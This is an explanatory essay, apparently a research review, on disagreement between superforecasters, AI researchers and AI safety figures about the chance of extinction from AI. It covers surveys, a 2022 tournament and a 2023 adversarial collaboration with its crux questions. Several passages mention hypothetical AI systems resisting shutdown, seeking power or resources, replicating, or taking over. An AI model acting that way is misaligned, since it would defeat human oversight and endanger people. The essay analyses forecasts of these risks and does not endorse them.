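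Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected that asking about extinction in this way already promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, had paid for the 2023 survey. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the methodology, and partly blamed her own terse account of the 2022 survey. The objection has some force. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. But someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, so this doesn't show that the 5% estimate is insincere.

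The groups closest to AI safety give much higher estimates than the AI profession as a whole. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of the big AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledged that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff were overrepresented.

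So it matters a great deal whom one asks, but concern about AI extends well beyond effective altruism. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% preferred faster progress and 34% slower, although the questions weren't the same.

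### Whether knowing more makes people worry more

Another explanation is that superforecasters gave low numbers because they hadn't studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between knowledge and worry among AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies, again about 10%. Field asked respondents how familiar they were with various ideas and how strongly they agreed with statements about AI, but didn't ask for probabilities.

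One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that certain goals, such as staying switched on, would be useful to AI systems with very different aims. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

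Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But the same results would appear if worry about AI led researchers to read about the risks. One researcher might read about instrumental convergence and become worried that an AI system could resist being switched off, while another might read about it because they were already worried. A survey taken on a single day would record both as knowledgeable and worried, so it could not show whether reading had changed anyone's mind.

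The link is also weaker than Field suggests by calling it strong. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the same fellowship programme that supported Field's study. They know the terms from their work and rarely call the risks overstated, so this small group may have produced much of the correlation.

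Field also ran an experiment that could separate the two explanations. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. If learning the arguments made people worry, those who read the warnings should have become more worried than those who read the article. Their views shifted slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because only 87 people got past the reading and a five-minute passage is a poor substitute for years of study.

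Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger survey. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues pointed out that being worried may lead people to think about the subject more. Even if thinking about it caused the whole difference, the higher estimate is less than double the lower one, while the experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

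The tournament also provides some evidence, because its superforecasters slightly lowered their median estimate after months of arguing with people who knew the subject. If a lack of exposure had kept their estimates low, more exposure should have raised them. However, they may not have had much real exposure.

### Complaints about the experts and the debate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had a reason to look for flaws in the tournament, because his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 33%, far above either group's median. He first considered whether the rewards had distorted the forecasts or the participants weren't competent, and rejected both explanations. He found that superforecasters and experts had given similar and sensible answers on subjects with plenty of historical data, such as natural epidemics and global warming.

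He was more impressed by the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also found the debate too scattered. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 of them. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

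McCluskey also described a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the participant accepted that the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that the participant had several other objections he never got round to raising. Many superforecasters thought that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

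Other participants were harsher. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another, from the same group as Damien Laird, who wrote a longer account of the tournament, remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. One participant believed that the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster.

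These complaints are good reasons to doubt that the debate fairly tested either side's best arguments, but they don't explain the gap well. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the Institute reported that its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI labs. Even if he was right that the experts knew little machine learning, the published machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave estimates far closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'.

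A few absurd answers also have little effect on a median. The superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, which takes some effort, gave lower estimates than the rest. If careless answers had pulled the median down, these more careful forecasters should have given higher estimates.

Limited debate could explain why the groups failed to converge, but not why they were so far apart before the debate began. The Institute's 2023 collaboration later tested whether a longer and more focused debate would bring more agreement.

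Alexander also considered whether the forecasts were out of date, because forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, most didn't want to change their estimates. Alexander lowered his own estimate to between 20% and 25%. He was reluctant to lower it further because he found the arguments McCluskey reported so poor. He also joked that he was following the example of the participants, who had seen each other's estimates and refused to change their own.

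### Five percent or one in 15 million

The Institute also asked college graduates outside the tournament to estimate the risk of extinction. One group answered in percentages, and its median was 5%. Another group saw the odds of some very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". Its median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The two sets of people are unlikely to have held such different beliefs. Most of them probably thought something like "it could happen, but it's very unlikely" and then looked for a number that fitted. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% looks low and 1% looks close to the bottom. To someone who has just read about events with odds of one in several million, 1 in 1,000 looks alarmingly high. When people have no firm view, their answers may depend more on the scale than on what they believe about extinction.

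The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. One reader proposed giving both groups examples and changing only the format, so that one group would read that a coin has a 50% chance of landing on tails and the other that it has a 1 in 2 chance.

Nobody knows whether the experts and superforecasters were susceptible to the same effect. A member of the Institute's staff was surprised by its size but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The forecasts partly support this, since both groups gave far less than 1% for extinction from AI by 2030 and so weren't treating 1% as the lowest number available. Grace and colleagues thought the researchers they surveyed might also be affected, though the researchers' expertise and mathematical training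 might reduce the effect.

A much smaller effect than 750,000-fold could still matter. If switching to odds made both groups divide their answers by ten, the experts' estimate would still be about eight times the superforecasters', but the gap would shrink from 2.6 percentage points to about 0.26. If it made the superforecasters divide by 1,000 and the experts by 10,000, their estimates would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, leaving almost no gap. There's no evidence that switching to odds would affect the experts ten times as much, but the tournament didn't test this.

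The background material could have influenced people too. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. One reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to this number while the superforecasters resisted it. A participant who had put extinction at 22% suspected instead that the highest estimates in the material, around 10%, had become the accepted "doomer" position, and that people were afraid to go above it. But both groups saw the same material, and the superforecasters still gave less than 0.5%. The material might explain why some experts gave similar answers, but not why it didn't sway the superforecasters.

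### Good forecasters who are worried

A good forecasting record does not seem to lead people reliably to low estimates. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters who had won public forecasting competitions, published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. On average, its members gave a 25% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

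That isn't an estimate of extinction, because AI systems could take over and leave many people alive. But the superforecasters put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity at only 2.13%, so the definitions are unlikely to explain all of the difference. In the summer of 2022, on a question that Alexander considered very similar to the tournament's, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, nearly three times the superforecasters' figure.

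Selection is a problem here too. Several members of Samotsvety were active in effective altruism, and Alexander suspected that Metaculus attracts people who are already worried about existential risk. But these examples show that people can forecast well on short-run questions and still be very worried about AI. They also suggest that the 0.38% partly reflects which good forecasters the Institute invited, just as the 3% partly reflects which experts it found.

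### How much of the gap these explanations can carry

A rough calculation can show how much of the gap might remain with a less selective group of experts. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave a 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the tournament, the AI experts' figure for extinction (3%) was a quarter of their figure for catastrophe (12%). If extinction also made up a quarter of the researchers' 5%, they would put it at about 1.25%, a little over three times the superforecasters' estimate, compared with eight times for the tournament's AI experts.

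The quarter is the weakest part of this calculation, because disempowerment needn't kill anyone. The gap would disappear if only about one in thirteen of the futures those researchers feared left fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. Using the 10% from the 2024 survey would widen the gap, but that figure came after two years of rapid progress in AI, while the superforecasters' 0.38% came before it. On these numbers, the choice of experts could explain a good part of the eightfold difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it unless researchers who fear extinction or disempowerment are thinking almost entirely of disempowerment.

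## The 2023 collaboration: eight weeks of debate and almost no convergence

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week debate among 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Half were in the skeptic group, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The other half, the concerned group, went from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

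### Why the Institute tried an adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree work on the dispute together, whereas they would usually run their own studies and then criticise each other's. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes opponents who jointly design decisive tests. Each side is also supposed to show that it can describe the other's position without caricature, and to say in advance what evidence would change its mind. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

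This is easiest when the two sides can run an experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a collaboration among consciousness researchers, who look for experiments whose results each rival theory predicts. No experiment will show in advance whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the Institute asked its participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their estimates.

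The Institute also wanted to know whether the 2022 tournament had failed to produce agreement because its debate was too shallow. Damien Laird had written in March 2023 that discussion in his team tailed off as the tournament went on. Rosenberg and colleagues later used the collaboration's results to answer better-known complaints by Scott Alexander and Peter McCluskey, but those came out in July, after the collaboration had ended, so the Institute can't have designed it as a reply to them. Rosenberg and colleagues also considered the opposite suspicion, that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their fears and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

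### Who took part

The Institute chose the skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, had explained their forecasts well and were pleasant to work with. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Several of those it found also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the two groups didn't simply differ in forecasting skill.

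Both groups held more extreme views than their counterparts in the tournament. The skeptics' starting median was about a quarter of the 0.38% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for extinction, and the concerned group's was about eight times the AI experts' 3%. The new question was slightly broader, since it also counted a lasting collapse to fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Broadening the question can't explain the skeptics' lower number, because it could only make the outcome more likely. The gap grew from eightfold to 250-fold largely because the Institute had invited different people.

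### What they did for eight weeks

The Institute first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, along with other material on AI risk that the funder's staff had recommended. Most also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

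Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate took place on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

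The Institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the Institute would pay for. The median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24. Even 31 hours on one subject is a lot compared with the tournament, where people spread their time over dozens of questions.

### How the estimates changed

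Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

| Group | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say whether they became more or less worried as a group. The most worried skeptic ended at 2%, just below the least worried member of the concerned group, who ended at 2.4%.

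In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one person can move it. In the concerned group, the participant in the middle went from 25% to 20% and was still in the middle at the end. If this person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would have stayed there too, even with everyone else's changes.

That participant credited events outside the debate, saying that people who mattered had taken the risk more seriously over the previous couple of months than expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to react.

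Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Besides the one in the middle, Rosenberg and colleagues count two others who attributed their lower estimates to policy responses. One halved an estimate of 60%, partly because the change in public opinion made a slowdown in AI research look more likely. The other went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the European Union and the United States, which they had mostly ignored in their original estimate. This could be a reaction to the news or a result of spending eight weeks thinking about a forecast.

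The other three had different reasons, or gave none:

- One went from 65% to 55% after discussions on the forum, and after making some quick forecasts for the project, gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.
- One went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected.
- One went from 4% to 2.4% without explanation.

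The first of these is the clearest case of the debate making a concerned participant less worried. The debate did so by changing the kind of disaster the person expected. They still gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that didn't cause extinction.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typo. The largest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%, by someone who had become worried that conflict might break out while AI systems were gaining control over people but weren't yet clearly superior. Another skeptic went from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly after learning how worried some AI developers were. This person had first gone up to 0.3%, but lowered the estimate while preparing for a call, after realising that an economy as small as the question required would mean that about 85% of people had died.

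One skeptic, whose initial forecast was one in 100 million, estimated a chance of about 50% that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. But someone who expects to be more worried later should already be more worried now, because today's forecast ought to be the average of the forecasts they expect to hold in the future. The skeptic saw the problem and raised the forecast tenfold, then tenfold again, admitting that the second increase had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

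In total, 11 of the 22 participants ended closer to the other group than they began. That isn't obviously a bad result for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But here the two sides began so far apart that small changes hardly narrowed the gap. A skeptic who moved from 0.1% to 0.2% would still be almost 20 percentage points away from someone at 20%.

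### If most people died but some survived

Some of the gap could have come from skeptics who expected AI to kill billions of people but leave scattered survivors. The Institute therefore asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The skeptics thought this was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so their forecasts did depend heavily on whether people would survive. But the concerned group's median was still 32 times the skeptics', and the gap in percentage points was wider than the gap on existential catastrophe.

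The wording should have made agreement easier, because it didn't require the AI to act on its own. One skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, gave 1.5% and noted that the question would also count a virus terrorists had designed with AI, or a nuclear war that broke out because AI had upset the balance of power. Blake called even this chance "exceptionally worrisome". Several other skeptics objected to the idea that they weren't worried, and one said the group regarded 1% as a high risk.

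### Whether each side understood the other

After the project, the Institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. It sorted the answers into themes, so readers can compare the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. In the table, "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Group | Its own arguments | In the other group's summary? |
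|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| | Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| | Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | Yes |
| | People will probably solve alignment and keep control | Roughly |
| | There isn't enough evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| | 2100 is too soon | No |
| Concerned | Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
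| | Past events are a poor guide to something this new | Yes |
| | AI is improving very fast | Yes |
| | AI systems with different aims will probably seek the same dangerous means, such as resources | Yes |
| | Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Yes |
| | Short-term incentives make developers careless | Yes |

(The "roughly" is because the concerned group's version was that people have controlled other dangerous technologies.)

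Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups mostly understood each other. Blake even wrote part of the concerned group's case in that group's voice, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one of the three misses. The skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right. This is the reverse of the skeptics' own first argument, so they may have had trouble recognizing it as an argument. The report quotes only one concerned participant making the point in the survey, but the skeptics had at least heard it, because another had explained it to Blake on a call.

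The concerned group's summary leaves out two arguments that turned out to be central to the disagreement, one about whether AI would want to kill people and the other about how soon it could. One member of the group wrote that there might be no point in killing everybody, and another thought that the delay in building AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting point. But these arguments weren't common enough for the Institute to list as themes.

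Summarizing an argument well is a fairly easy test, because people can do it without seeing why anyone finds the argument convincing. The Institute's staff also judged the match themselves, knowing who had written what. A harder test would have been to mix real and imitation arguments and ask members of each group to pick out the ones their own side had written.

In some forum arguments, people also thought their opponents had missed the point. Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI specialist at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov argued that engineers normally give a system limited goals, such as making plenty of paper clips within a fixed time and budget, so it would have nothing to gain from seizing the planet. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that Plakhov was mostly attacking a view that worried machine-learning researchers don't hold. Wesley then cited a paper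 extending earlier results on why AI systems would seek power, which had already covered some systems with limited goals.

The Institute asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood by it. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Some participants added that their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

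### How much the failure to agree can show

In the summary of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues call their results "moderate" evidence against the idea that the groups disagree because of shallow debate, weak participants or misunderstanding. In the conclusion they call the evidence "strong". "Moderate" is more accurate, mainly because of how they chose the participants.

Every skeptic had already been through months of arguments about AI in the tournament and had ended it with a risk estimate below 1%. Anyone those arguments had persuaded wasn't eligible. The collaboration therefore tested whether more debate would move people who hadn't been persuaded the first time. It is weaker evidence of how a superforecaster who had never thought about AI would react to 80 hours of careful argument.

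This also weakens a conclusion that one reader drew in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. That would be a serious problem for the concerned group if the Institute had picked the superforecasters at random, but it's a smaller one because the Institute picked them partly for their low estimates. The skeptics' arguments also did little to persuade the concerned group, some of whom had good forecasting records too.

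The same reader thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because its members may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. This may be partly right, but superforecasters' reputations and friendships could bias them too, and nobody measured either group's motives.

Critics had doubted that the tournament's experts knew enough about machine learning or the case for AI risk. Asking Open Philanthropy, a funder that took the risk seriously, to recommend participants was a sensible way to find people who knew that case well. But people recommended by one organisation's staff are likely to share friends, reading and perhaps sources of income. They are a sample of one school of thought about AI, so their 20% figure shouldn't be read as the view of AI researchers in general, who gave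 lower figures in the surveys.

The skeptics also did more of the work. They read the other side's essays, questioned its experts and put in more than twice as many hours. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching reading list for the concerned group. The study is therefore a reasonable test of whether skeptics become worried once they know the arguments, but a weaker test of whether spending time with good skeptics makes worried people less worried.

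The debate also coincided with news that could have changed people's forecasts. A third group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating would have shown how much of the change came from the debate. Without one, we only have people's own accounts of why they changed their minds. The news may also have pushed in both directions, since GPT-4 could make someone more worried about what AI can do and the political reaction could make the same person less worried. If these effects cancelled out, a forecast could have stayed at 30% even though the news affected it.

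*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that gives a theoretical reason to expect people who understand each other to agree. If two perfectly rational people start with the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate and that the other is rational, their estimates must be equal. The usual objection to applying this to real disputes is that people start with different beliefs, as these 22 did. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly say that the groups began with different assumptions and got little new evidence about AI from talking to each other.

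One skeptic did update in the spirit of Aumann's result. After seeing that most people had given higher forecasts, this participant doubled their own to 0.02%, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Because they had cut it sharply before then, it was still only a fifth of their initial forecast.

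## What evidence by 2030 would change each side's mind?

The 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument, but they could still name events that would make the skeptics more worried or the concerned participants less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute called questions about such events cruxes, and asked both groups to look for ones that would have an answer by 2030. It expected one of the best cruxes they found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

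### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants suggested cruxes on their video calls and in forum threads on topics such as robotics and policy. The staff added their own, for a total of about 250. Every two weeks, the staff quickly turned about 11 of the most promising into yes-or-no questions, for a total of 33. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these "flash" forecasts.

The staff then wrote four questions more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each. Three of them had deadlines in 2030:

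- whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI models
- whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first
- whether the US government would adopt at least five of 12 AI policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed

The fourth ran to 2070 and asked whether world output would ever jump by more than 15% in a year.

For every question, each participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if it was. The Institute used these and the participant's starting estimate of the risk to calculate the estimate after a "no". Suppose someone starts at 25%, thinks a yes has a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% after a yes. The yes cases contribute 0.2 × 6.2 = 1.24 percentage points to the 25%. The no cases, which have an 80% chance, must contribute the other 23.76 points, so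 the estimate after a no is 23.76 ÷ 0.8 = 29.7%.

### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues use those numbers to illustrate a good crux for a concerned participant. Their matching example is a skeptic at 1%, who also gives the crux a 20% chance and would go to 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no. Both pairs average back to the starting estimate:

- Concerned: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%
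- Skeptic: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1.002%, or 1% after rounding

The participants' real forecasts also average back, but only because the Institute calculated each person's second estimate from the first, so this doesn't show that the participants were consistent.

Value of information (VOI) measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. The Institute defined it using the logarithmic score, which rewards people for putting a high probability on what actually happens. If a person's estimate moves from p to q, and q is the better estimate, the expected improvement in their score is:

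KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. VOI is the average improvement over both answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

VOI = P(yes) × KL(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × KL(estimate if no, estimate now)

With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the Institute's published examples, the concerned participant gains 0.0536 from a yes and 0.0025 from a no. The VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. The same calculation gives about 0.0023 for the skeptic.

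The Institute compared those numbers with the maximum possible VOI, which would come from learning for certain whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. That maximum is 0.244 for someone who puts the risk at 25% and 0.0243 for someone who puts it at 1%. The concerned participant's and the skeptic's cruxes therefore have about 5% and 9.5% of their respective maximums.

Rosenberg and colleagues built these examples to match their results. For each participant's most informative question, the median share was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptic group. These figures are probably too high. Most of the forecasts took ten minutes, and choosing each person's most informative question from 37 rough answers tends to favor questions that look informative because of errors in those answers.

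The Institute chose logarithms because it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. Logarithms help, but the second move still scores almost nine times as high as the first. Dividing each score by the value of a crystal ball puts the first move ahead, so the resulting shares are the better way to compare the two groups.

### Why someone at 0.1% can't expect a big change

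The median skeptic started at 0.1%, which leaves little room to expect a large increase, because a consistent estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates the skeptic might hold later. If the skeptic saw a 20% chance of learning something by 2030 that would raise the estimate to 1%, those cases alone would add 0.2 percentage points to that average, twice the starting estimate. The chance of ever reaching 1% can therefore be at most 10%, and the chance of reaching 10% at most 1%.

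A skeptic can expect to change her estimate very little by 2030 and still be open to changing her mind. If she thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening, she expects to learn almost nothing from waiting for it, even if it would make her ten times more worried. The Institute also listed "red flags", events that would greatly increase someone's worry however unlikely they were. The median skeptic would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% after two escalating AI disasters, but she put the chance of those disasters happening by 2030 at only about one in 400.

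Rosenberg and colleagues also recalculated the value of information (VOI) using the other group's probability for each event. For the question about dangerous abilities in AI models, this made the skeptics' median VOI about 120 times higher. If the concerned group is right about the probability of finding such abilities, many skeptics should expect to learn far more from the answer than they do now.

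### What each group most wanted to know

The table shows the highest-ranked questions with 2030 deadlines for both groups. Each figure is a group median, and the medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average back to the group's starting estimate. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptic: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
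|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
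| The median tournament superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters see a 90% chance that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
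| The US and China join an international body on AI safety standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment. The skeptics cared more about weapons and about seeing an AI system seize power or interfere in something. This fits their arguments that killing everyone is hard and that there is little evidence AI would have that goal. A theoretical solution to alignment would almost remove the median concerned participant's fear but wouldn't change the median skeptic's estimate. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance.

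Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were five well-known alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah). The median member rated that question 2.43% as informative as knowing the eventual outcome for certain. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said it wouldn't affect their estimates. One, called Gus in the report, thought the researchers reasoned so differently that a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them.

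The skeptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. To the median skeptic, the answer would be 1.15% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause human extinction. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters from that tournament, so they were partly forecasting their own future opinions.

The Institute thought participants were more likely to be treating a change in their peers' views as evidence than simply following their friends. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would change yours too. Under either explanation, this kind of crux is of limited use for settling the dispute, because it leaves out what the researchers or superforecasters would have seen.

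### Questions that would tell them little

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups:

- whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI alone would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps
- whether four peer-reviewed studies would show AI models adopting intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, that serve many different ends
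- whether at least 40% of a panel of scientists from other fields would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals
- whether AI would become a much higher priority for one US political party than the other
- whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release

The result on economic growth is surprising, because many people treat rapid growth as a sign that powerful AI has arrived. But some participants saw no clear link between growth and danger, and some noted that 4% growth wouldn't be very unusual, since the US had reached it in the late 1990s. The threshold may have been too low. The Institute's question about 15% growth in a single year before 2070 was the most informative of all the questions for the concerned group, at 8.93% of a crystal ball for the median member.

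Several measures of what AI can do would also barely change the median skeptic's estimate of the risk. Both groups expected AI to be able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 (65% in the concerned group and 70% among the skeptics), but the median skeptic's estimate would be 0.12% whether or not it did. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics, compared with 10% in the concerned group, but a solution wouldn't worry the median skeptic much either. The skeptics doubt that AI will want to harm people and that it could kill everyone, and an impressive ability does little to change that.

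The concerned group gave an 80% chance that AI testing would be required before 2030, and the skeptics gave 10%, one of their largest disagreements about any event before that date. The outcome will show which group understood AI policy better, but it won't bring them closer on extinction risk, because required testing wouldn't change the median estimate in either group.

A crux can also fail because of how its question is worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would seek things like resources and survival regardless of their final goals, but the question about four published studies still had no value for the median participant. One concerned participant said such behavior would be easy to demonstrate, and another said everything depended on who judged the demonstrations.

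Even when the median person would learn nothing from a question, others in the group might. The rankings are also uncertain because each group had only 11 people. To test them, the Institute repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, with the same person allowed to appear more than once. The concerned group's top two questions, on 15% growth and the alignment researchers, stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question beat each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but much of the rest of their ranking was noise.

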